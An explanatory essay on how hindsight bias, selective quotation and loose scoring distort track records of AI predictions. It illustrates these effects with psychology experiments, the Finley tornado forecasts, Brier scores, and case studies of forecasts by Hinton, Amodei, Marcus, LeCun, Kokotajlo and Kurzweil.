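# Selection effects and hindsight bias in track records of AI predictions

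## What a track record is and how it can mislead

A track record is a summary of how a person's past predictions turned out. People who argue about artificial intelligence often cite track records because they expect whoever was right before to be the better guide to what comes next. But the same predictions can produce very different records. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), scored his seven predictions for 2024 as seven out of seven, while a critic gave them 3.25. The scores differ because of how each interpreted the predictions and judged what happened that year.

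Much of the argument concerns scaling, which means making AI models more capable by building them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. If scaling keeps working, the money going into data centres may be well spent and governments have little time to prepare. If it stalls, investors and regulators are planning for advances that will come much later than they expect. The technical evidence can be read in more than one way, so both sides cite track records. Sceptics point to breakthroughs that enthusiasts said were coming but that did not arrive on time, while optimists point to things that neural networks did after sceptics had said they could not.

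### From statement to score

Suppose a columnist writes in January that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will disappoint that year. For the prediction to become part of a track record, someone has to remember it, pick it for scoring, interpret it, grade it and add the grade to others. Different people may do these things, sometimes years apart.

A track record can mislead when the original forecast was vague. The columnist gave no probability and didn't say how to measure disappointment, so the prediction fits many possible outcomes in December. The columnist could later call it a hit and an opponent could call it a miss without either of them lying. Memory can also distort the record, because people tend to remember a forecast as closer to what happened than it was. This is one form of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it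 was more predictable than it seemed beforehand.

The columnist may have published sixty forecasts that year, and a scorer who wants to count only ten needs a rule for choosing them. That rule, stated or not, is called claim sampling. If the ten chosen are not typical of the sixty, the track record suffers from a selection effect.

To interpret the sentence, the scorer must turn "disappoint" into something checkable, such as the share of large firms still using agents in December. Resolution criteria are a written test, set in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. Without them, the scorer chooses the test afterwards and may be swayed by sympathy or hostility towards the columnist.

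A track record depends partly on who grades the predictions and when. In self-grading, the predictor has an interest in the result. Independent grading removes that interest, though the grader may still have views. Either kind of grader must also judge the evidence as it stood on a particular day, the grading date, because a forecast without a deadline can look wrong in December and right the following June. Graders can also award a partial, a verdict between hit and miss that often counts as half a point, so a lenient grader and a severe one can give very different scores even if neither marks a hit where the other marks a miss.

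The last step is adding up the results. A total such as eight out of ten treats all ten predictions as equally hard, so a forecaster who predicted only what everyone expected can get the same score as one who predicted something unexpected. To tell them apart, a reader needs a baseline, meaning the score that a simple rule or an informed person at the time would have got on the same predictions.

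### Hindsight bias

Psychologists have studied one of these distortions, hindsight bias, for half a century. In their review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) give the example of a voter who in August 2008 thinks Barack Obama has about a 60% chance of winning the presidency, but after his victory in November believes the chance in August was at least 80%. They distinguish this bias from learning. People learn when they revise their plans after seeing an outcome, but they make an error when they use the outcome to judge what they or others should have known earlier. Similarly, later evidence can establish whether a forecast about AI came true, but we can judge how bold or foolish the forecast was only from the evidence available when it was made.

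Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar historical event or clinical case. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group, so three of these groups were given a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

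Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False outcomes also raised the estimates. The average probability of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students told that it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and the probability rose in all of them, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Readers who believed the British had won found a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats far more relevant than did readers who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff named the effect creeping determinism.

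Two further experiments are more relevant to grading. In one, Fischhoff told students an ending and then asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The rise was still 9.2 points, which was not statistically significantly different from 10.8. In the other, students who knew the ending had to guess the answers of fellow students who had not known it, which is the same task a grader performs when deciding that "everybody could see that coming". The rise there was 8.7 points.

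The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. A CIA chapter on intelligence analysis (1999) summarises these results by saying that knowing an outcome approximately doubles its perceived probability. But with four possible endings, the average starting probability is about 25%, and a rise of 10.8 points takes it to roughly 36%. The odds, not the probability, nearly doubled, rising by a factor of 1.96.

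The design is also open to the objection that readers who learn how a colonial war ended may really have learnt something about colonial wars. Fischhoff conceded that for a unique event nobody can say what the right probability was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) avoided this problem by comparing people's memories of their forecasts with the forecasts they had written down. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Nobody told them that a memory test would follow. Some time after the trip, they tried to reproduce their original numbers and then marked which of the events they believed had happened.

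About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% among students tested two weeks after their forecasts and 84% among those tested three to six months after. That difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the groups came from different classes, so the evidence that the bias grows with time is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened, with 57% remembering probabilities that were too low, hardly more than expected by chance.

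The students' original forecasts were decent, except that 10% of the events they had given no chance happened, as far as they knew. In the forecasts they remembered making, there were almost no such errors. Forecasters who score themselves from memory would therefore find fewer errors to learn from than their written forecasts contain.

Later work found a small to moderate average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the shift in judgment. They estimated that the bias might change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, and possibly of nobody. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found a mean difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results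 are close, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 standard deviations. A difference of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not know it would.

Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are closer to what graders of AI predictions face. They also found that the effects were no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, likewise reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

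Direct repetitions of the 1975 work have given mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in the replication atlas FORRT lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The two failures may share data, because their titles and summaries are so similar. On balance the bias looks real, but its size in any one setting looks hard to predict.

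Roese and Vohs distinguish three forms of hindsight bias: distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), a sense of inevitability ("It had to happen") and a belief in one's own foresight ("I knew it would happen"). One form can occur without the others. In the experiment behind *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations moved towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it had been went down. So a commentator can be surprised by an event and still misremember having half expected it.

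### Selection effects

Hindsight bias distorts how people judge a prediction, while a selection effect distorts which predictions they judge, so it can mislead even when every verdict is right. For example, if a forecaster made forty predictions and twenty came true, an admirer could collect eight memorable ones, seven of them correct, and report a success rate of 88%. A detractor could collect another eight, two of them correct, and report 25%. Even if both graded every prediction correctly, neither figure would match the true rate of 50%, and more careful grading would not fix that.

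According to the CIA chapter, people outside the executive branch who do not regularly read the agency's intelligence reports judge their quality largely from investigations of known failures, so they never see the correct and uneventful estimates. Hindsight bias adds to the distortion, because investigators who know of the disaster tend to think that the analysts should have seen it coming.

The two faults can also reinforce each other. The memory shift was weaker for events that had not happened, and Fischhoff and Beyth suggested this might be because people barely notice non-events. If so, people may overlook correct forecasts by AI sceptics, who often predict that something will not happen, because no event reminds anyone of the forecast. Optimists whose predicted breakthroughs fail to appear benefit for the same reason, at least until somebody looks up their predictions.

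### Hit rate, baseline, calibration and the Brier score

Even a complete and fairly graded list of predictions has to be summarised somehow, most commonly by the hit rate, the share of predictions that came true. A forecaster can get a high hit rate without any skill. This weakness has been known since 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the experiment and the response to it. Finley issued 2,803 forecasts of whether conditions in a district favoured tornadoes, and 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%.

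"Nothing unusual will happen this year" works the same way. It is nearly always right because unusual events are rare, but the same prediction can be made every year, so it doesn't help a listener tell a quiet year from a year of upheaval. Saying "no tornado" 2,803 times would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred. Finley correctly forecast 28 of them, but CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* calculates that 72% of his tornado warnings were false alarms. In AI, the cautious version is a list of things that no company will achieve by December. Enthusiasts can make equally safe predictions, such as that new models will beat old ones and spending will go up.

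A yes-or-no forecast also hides how sure the forecaster was. Where forecasters state probabilities, a scorer can check their calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the predictions come true: of all the events to which someone gave 70%, about 70% should happen. The usual single number for such forecasts is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau's Brier (1950), whose *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* opens with the difficulty of agreeing on any "scale of goodness" for forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

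Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25.

Imagine ten striking events that might happen in a year, of which two do. One forecaster rules out all ten. Another knows that about one in five such events happens, and gives each a 20% chance. A third, who has studied the matter, gives 60% to four of the events, including the two that happen, and 10% to the other six. The hit rate counts any forecast above 50% as a "yes".

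| Forecast | Hit rate | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for all ten | 8 of 10 | Poor: two "impossible" events happened | 0.20 |
| 20% for all ten | 8 of 10 | Exact: two in ten happened | 0.16 |
| 60% for four, 10% for six | 8 of 10 | Fair: two of the four happened, none of the six | 0.11 |

The hit rate does not distinguish the three forecasters. The third forecaster's score comes from two events at 60% that happened (0.16 each), two at 60% that did not (0.36 each) and six at 10% that did not (0.01 each), for a total of 1.10 and an average of 0.11. The second forecaster has the best calibration in the table but cannot tell which events are coming, so calibration alone does not prove insight either. That forecaster is still a good baseline, because it shows that the third forecaster's 0.11 is better than the 0.16 a simple rule achieves.

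The choice of formula still affects the score. Finley's critics each proposed a measure that gave credit only for success beyond chance. On the same 2,803 forecasts, Gilbert's measure gave 0.22, the logician C. S. Peirce's 0.52 and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle's 0.14. All three counted correctly but disagreed about how heavily to penalize false alarms and how to allow for luck.

Most public statements about AI give a scorer much less to work with than Finley did. According to the CIA chapter, the agency's estimates rarely came with numerical probabilities, and nobody could say for certain whether many of the events had occurred within the stated time. A columnist's forecast that agents will disappoint has the same problems. Without probabilities, a scorer can't compute a Brier score or calibration unless they invent the numbers. They can still compute a hit rate, but someone has to build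 the baseline after the event by asking what an informed person would have expected at the time. Fischhoff's students got a similar question wrong by 8.7 points.

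## Famous misses and forgotten hits

Most people never see a full list of anyone's AI predictions and judge the speaker by a few quotations repeated in headlines and arguments. Four of the most repeated come from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, who expected AI to advance quickly, and from Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who doubted that the methods of the day would go far enough. All four predictions are harder to grade when quoted in full than in the version people remember.

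### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made his remark at a Creative Destruction Lab conference in Toronto, which the lab dates to 27 October 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious that within five years" deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, would "do better than radiologists". The New Republic also includes a sentence that people usually leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

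The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software would learn to read scans, but whether hospitals would then need fewer radiologists depended on much that he had not studied, since diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Hinton also left it unclear whether "better" meant better at reading images or better at the whole job.

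The five-year version failed under either interpretation. In 2025, most radiology models still checked one type of image for a single condition, according to a review by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. The deadline for the ten-year version was October 2026. By then, the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in a decade and employers were short of them, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. The advice was therefore bad, but headcount is a poor test of the forecast, because Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, however good the software is.

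A better test came less than six weeks before the ten years ended. 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a model from Alibaba's research academy and a hospital in Zhejiang that looks for 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. The model and 26 radiologists read CT scans of the same 300 patients. On average, the model did better than 23 of the radiologists, and three senior ones did slightly better than the model. Doctors normally also have the patient's history and laboratory results, and abdominal CT is only one part of radiology. A grader who took Hinton to mean reading images could reasonably score his prediction as partly correct, but one who took him to mean the whole job would have to score it as wrong.

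In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong on timing but not direction, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports. In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said his timing was off by about a factor of three. Tripling the five years he gave in 2016 moves the date to about 2031.

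People who quote the remark often change its terms. The entry *Geoffrey Hinton* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, omits the ten-year sentence, lists 2021 as the predicted date and judges the result by the number of radiologists. Yet Hinton repeated the longer date to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* allowed him until November 2026 but expected radiologists to be "completely replaceable" by then except where regulations required a doctor, which is a much harder test than reading scans better than radiologists do.

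### Amodei on code

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code": "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He was less sure of the next step, saying that "in twelve months, we may be in a world" where AI was "writing essentially all of the code".

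Three days later, Fortune (2025) kept the "may" in its article but changed it to "will" in the caption under Amodei's photograph. The article also changed "the code" to "all the code produced". Amodei had not specified whose code he meant, and whether his forecasts came true depends on that. The 90% forecast was due between June and September 2025. That October he said it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Nobody has a reliable count for all the world's programmers, but 90% was almost certainly too high. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which still falls short of essentially all code worldwide.

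Amodei added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive while they still had those tasks, but thought it would eventually take over those tasks too. People who quote the forecast as a prediction that programmers would be out of work by 2026 leave out these remarks.

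In the same interview, Amodei made the larger forecast that in two to four years models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do any remote work. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, so this is the only one of these predictions that a scorer could give a Brier score without inventing a probability. At 75%, the score would be 0.06 if the forecast came true and 0.56 if it did not. The window runs from March 2027 to March 2029, so it is still open. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be fair for the larger forecast, but it is several times longer than the three to six months he gave for code.

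### Marcus's wall

Nautilus published Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* on 10 March 2022. The title is unqualified, but in the text Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had shown little or no gain on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He gave no date by which readers could judge whether he was right.

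Anyone grading Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" therefore has to choose a date to judge it by. A reader commenting on his newsletter chose March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a significant advance on GPT-3. Models have since improved enormously, including at reasoning. If the title meant that deep learning was about to stop getting much better, it was wrong within a year and is more clearly wrong in December 2026.

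Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The text partly supports this reading, since he argued that getting better at predicting words was different from genuine comprehension. But he also named measures on which progress was faltering at the time, and later models did better on several of them, so the AGI reading defends the essay only if those passages are ignored.

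In most of the essay, Marcus argues for hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software. He thought the idea was catching on, and wrote, "For the first time in 40 years, I finally feel some optimism about AI." He counted AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, as a hybrid because it paired a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. By that standard, a chatbot that writes and runs a program to check its arithmetic is also a hybrid, and this part of the essay has held up well. But the standard is so loose that almost any modern AI product would meet it.

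Marcus opened the essay with Hinton's remark about radiologists, and he left out the ten-year sentence.

### LeCun and the table

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "I don't think we can train a machine to be intelligent purely from text." His example was an object on a table, which moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun believed this was so obvious that no text explained it. He said of a machine trained on text, however powerful, "your GPT 5000 or whatever it is, it's never gonna learn about this".

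A forecast containing "never" has no due date, but a single counterexample can refute it. Within about a year of LeCun's remark, chatbots trained only on text could answer the table question correctly. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites the remark as an example of a sceptic proved wrong by the next model. LeCun was probably right that few writers spell the fact out, but a model can infer it from many descriptions of people carrying trays and moving furniture. The evidence against his claim comes from the early text-only models, since the best models of 2026 also learn from images and would be a poor test of it.

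LeCun's broader claim about intelligence is harder to settle because he gave no test for it. He still holds it, and told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that "we're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," although he accepted that language models work for coding and mathematics.

In the 2022 interview, LeCun also made forecasts that people seldom quote. He thought that a system trained to predict what happens next in a video could acquire some physical common sense. He also expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to become "either obsolete or useless or easy" once machines could learn good predictive models of the world. AI companies have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason. That looks bad for the forecast, but it applied only once machines could learn such predictive models, and nobody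 can say for certain that they can.

### A hit that made a reputation

People can also choose a forecaster because of a success. In August 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "He got it all right," but immediately noted some errors. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

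OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He left in 2024 and founded the group that wrote AI 2027, a more ambitious scenario. Alexander was helping with that project when he praised the earlier post, so he had an interest in its reputation. He also gave his verdict in April 2025, before 2026, the year in the post's title, had begun. He said the post came two years before ChatGPT, but it was about sixteen months. The post is still impressive to read, but Alexander gave an overall impression of it and did not score it claim by claim.

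After AI 2027 appeared, a reader asked Kokotajlo how bold his 2021 post had been when he wrote it. The reader had known little about the field in 2021 and found the post startlingly prescient, particularly because it foresaw disappointments, such as heavy investment in applications that didn't quite work, as well as advances. But the reader wondered whether a well-informed person in 2021 would have found it rather ordinary. Kokotajlo replied that it had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right.

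This recollection covers only a few acquaintances and was made years later by someone who knew how things had turned out. It is still some evidence that Kokotajlo deserves less credit. His post did extremely well compared with what the public expected, but its advantage over what researchers at the leading laboratories expected may have been small. Seeing early which trends matter is a skill, but it gives less of an advantage once everybody is watching them.

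Choosing forecasters for their past successes also selects for luck. Suppose 1,000 people publish five-year scenarios. Twenty of them have real insight and a 30% chance of being right, while the other 980 have a 2% chance. On average, 6 of the insightful forecasters succeed, along with about 20 of the others. A forecaster picked at random from those who succeeded has a 23% chance of having real insight, compared with 2% for one picked from all 1,000, so success is evidence of insight. But the average successful forecaster has less than a 9% chance of being right again.

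A detailed scenario is better evidence than a single correct prediction, because it contains many claims that could have failed. How much better depends on how independent the claims are. Many of Kokotajlo's claims follow from one assumption, that language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. If that assumption held, several of the claims were likely to hold too.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), found that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgment. In their mathematical model, forecasters who give too much weight to their own noisy information make more extreme forecasts, so they are the most likely to have predicted an extreme outcome when one happens. Denrell and Fang then ran two laboratory experiments and examined the economic forecasts that the Wall Street Journal collected from professional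 economists between 2002 and 2005. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst overall record.

Their result is about numerical forecasts made every six months, so it applies only loosely to AI scenarios. It applies to Kokotajlo only to the extent that his post was extreme. If insiders already agreed with the post, it was not a wild guess, but he also deserves less credit for departing from the consensus.

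### Fame and excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, which avoided the problem of selecting forecasts because they had come true. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about two decades, they gave him some 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question offered three possible futures, in which something stayed about the same, increased or decreased.

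The experts in Tetlock's study did on average roughly as well as someone who gave each of three possible outcomes equal probability, and simple statistical rules did better. The experts whom journalists consulted most often tended to be more overconfident than their obscure colleagues and, if anything, less accurate. Tetlock's explanation was that experts who apply one big idea to everything make good media guests because they give clear and dramatic answers, while those who draw on many ideas forecast better but hedge. His experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies, so the finding is only suggestive for AI, but it is a reason to doubt that the most quoted people on either side have the best records.

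Tetlock also recorded how experts reacted when they were wrong. Few admitted they had simply made an error. Some argued that the predicted event had almost happened, or would have happened without some outside shock. Others said they were only early. Experts whose forecasts had come true relied on such arguments much less, and seldom suggested they had been lucky.

An excuse of this kind can be correct, since some events do nearly happen and some forecasts are only early. Hinton's "wrong on timing" is one such excuse, and the Chinese CT study gives it some support. But forecasters can make the same excuse for every failed forecast that could still come true, including those that never will. The excuse is more credible when the forecaster names a new date and accepts a miss if that date passes too. A factor of three at least implies a new date.

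### Why predictions of continuity get little credit

Alexander's *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama*, in Astral Codex Ten, also describes how people judge predictions mainly after dramatic events. The sixteenth-century astrologer Nostradamus left 942 vague, undated verses, so his admirers can find one that fits any great event. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy was the final form of government, and commentators have declared him refuted at every upheaval since, from the attacks of September 2001 to the invasion of Ukraine. Alexander himself would give the theory a C-minus, but he points out that the quiet years in between never count in its favour, because newspapers don't report that a prediction of continuity still holds.

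Alexander expected the same to happen to Marcus. Suppose enthusiasts predict fifty huge advances over ten years and only one arrives. A sceptic who doubted all fifty should get credit for being right about 49, but people will bring up the sceptic's doubts only when the one advance makes the news. A sceptic who then points to the other 49 will sound as if they are making excuses. Alexander saw a second problem for people who say that the media exaggerate AI. If they are right, the media will go on exaggerating, and each exaggerated story will look like new evidence against them.

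Scoring all fifty claims would correct the first injustice, but it would not show that the sceptic could tell which advance was coming. Always forecasting "no tornado" in Finley's day would likewise have shown no skill.

Alexander's fifty advances are part of a thought experiment in which the sceptic is right. In the same essay, he said that he himself expected many huge advances, and many have arrived. His argument therefore explains how people would treat a sceptic who was right, but it doesn't show that Marcus was right.

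The radiologists fit Alexander's rule poorly, because journalists have repeatedly reported their survival even though it is a case of continuity. Hinton had named a profession and a number of years, which gave writers a vivid contrast and an anniversary. But they present the story as Hinton's error and seldom mention anyone who predicted the outcome. Gans and two co-authors had predicted it in their book *Prediction Machines*, which listed five roles for humans in medical imaging that would last at least into the medium term. Years later, Gans went back to check that they hadn't simply repeated Hinton, found the passage and announced, "Now I can gloat."

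### Do people remember misses more than hits?

The cases here don't support a general rule that people remember misses and forget hits. Kokotajlo's hit launched his career, and Nostradamus has been famous for centuries for supposed hits, while his admirers ignore the hundreds of verses that match nothing.

A better predictor of whether a prediction gets quoted is whether it helps the person quoting it. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, uses Hinton's miss to argue that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. Patrick O'Donnell and Jones (2026), who run training schemes for health workers, quote it without any time frame in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, an article on the shortage of imaging staff. Aschenbrenner, who expects very rapid progress, quotes LeCun. Marcus's essay is the most telling example because both sides use it. A critic cites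 its title as a miss, while Marcus cites its phrase "diminishing returns" as something he said first. Both are citing the same essay, so a general tendency to remember misses cannot explain why they use it differently.

These few examples are all famous, so they cannot show how often either thing happens. To measure that, a researcher would have to sample predictions before their outcomes were known, wait, and then count how often each speaker's supporters and opponents quoted the hits and the misses. Quite possibly, both effects exist and opponents are more diligent than supporters.

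Either famous misses or forgotten hits would be enough to distort a track record. If a forecaster made 100 claims, 60 of them true, and people quoted each false claim three times as often as each true one, two-thirds of the quotations would be of false claims.

| Claims | Number | Times quoted, each | Quotations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| False | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| All | 100 | – | 180 |

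Someone who judges the forecaster by these quotations sees 60 true claims in 180, an apparent hit rate of 33%. If *h* is the real hit rate and people quote misses *k* times as often as hits, then

apparent hit rate = *h* / (*h* + *k*(1 − *h*))

With *k* = 3, a forecaster would need a real hit rate of 75% to look right half the time. Among admirers who quote the hits three times as often as the misses, *k* is one third, and the same 60 true claims produce an apparent hit rate of 82%. A reader who knew *k* could calculate the true rate of 60%, but nobody has measured *k* for predictions about AI.

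## Ray Kurzweil: one record, three grades

People usually judge Hinton or Marcus by a sentence or a title, but Ray Kurzweil left a much longer list of predictions to check. In 1999 Kurzweil, an American inventor of speech recognition software and reading machines for the blind, published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. It contains well over a hundred predictions for 2009 alone, about computers, schools, medicine and war as well as AI.

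Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 at 86% correct. Volunteers recruited by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong judged the same predictions true or weakly true about 43% of the time. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%, but most of the predictions Luu graded were not for 2009.

### How Kurzweil reached 86%

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups, which total 127. John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that a few months earlier, in January 2010, Kurzweil had found 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them (94%) in the top two groups.

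Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a year or two. He counted these as successes partly because the book set its dates by decade. He also argued that his critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, or that the things he described would never happen, not that he was a few years early. His example was a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in conversation. If no computer passes until 2033, Kapor will win, but Kurzweil says his own vision of the future will still have been essentially correct.

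That is a reasonable answer to someone who said "never", but a weaker defence of a score for dated predictions. Kurzweil himself says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie points out that a company that relied on Kurzweil's dates for computer-driven cars or live speech translation could have been in trouble.

Predictions that came true late explain little of the dispute, however, because Kurzweil still gives himself 78% without them. His interpretation of his own words matters much more. For example, he predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a network. He got close to twelve by counting the phone, camera and music player in someone's pockets, then the printer and other machines on the desk, and noting that many of these devices contain several computers. He expected chips with more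 than one core to push the total past a dozen soon, and marked the prediction essentially correct. He also marked as correct a prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, citing evidence that included a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets.

### Armstrong's volunteers

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his few errors. He said one commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the rest. Armstrong avoided this selection effect in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) by having the whole set of predictions for 2009 graded. He split them into 172 statements and found nine volunteers through the forums LessWrong and Reddit. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they liked on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.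 One volunteer marked all 172 and another only 10. Together they made 531 assessments.

Armstrong's companion post on the method includes his instructions to the graders. He gave the predictions extra time to come true, until 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. He told graders not to penalize trivial predictions, but to give ambiguous ones no benefit of the doubt. They were to count a prediction as correct only if a reader in 1999 could have understood it and gained something by believing it.

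The volunteers gave 228 favourable assessments out of 531, or 43%. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports this as 42%. Averaging the volunteers' separate scores changes the paper's results by about a percentage point, so the volunteer who graded everything did not distort the total.

A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher, and 30% of its grades were favourable. Its members chose which statements to grade. They covered all but one, but most statements had only one grader. Armstrong also left out the instruction to ignore neighbouring statements, so one false statement may have counted against the one next to it.

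### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who volunteered to grade them, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The 34 graders made 3,078 assessments, an average of 91 each.

Armstrong used the same scale with a tighter deadline. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he asked whether each statement was true in 2019, with no grace period. He told graders to ignore the effects of the pandemic, which had just moved classes and meetings online, as Kurzweil had expected by 2019.

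| Grade | Predictions for 2009 (531 assessments) | Predictions for 2019 (3,078 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The grades for 2019 are clearly worse. Some of the drop may come from the lost grace period, but forecasting twenty years ahead is also harder than forecasting ten.

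The 2019 percentages are shares of the assessments, although Slashdot, which published them, described them as shares of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu considers such totals meaningless because graders could skip statements. Skipping matters less in the 2020 study, because graders made 3,078 of a possible 3,570 assessments, and excluding the four who skipped around left the results the same to two significant figures. The 12% is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen grader would call a randomly chosen statement true.

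Luu preferred to average the grades for each statement, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and round to the nearest grade. By that method, only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) rounded to "true". But averages move towards the middle when graders disagree. If 80% of graders call a statement true and 20% call it false, its average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, where 52% of the assessments were "false" but only 32 statements (30%) rounded to "false". The 3% figure should therefore be quoted together with the 30%.

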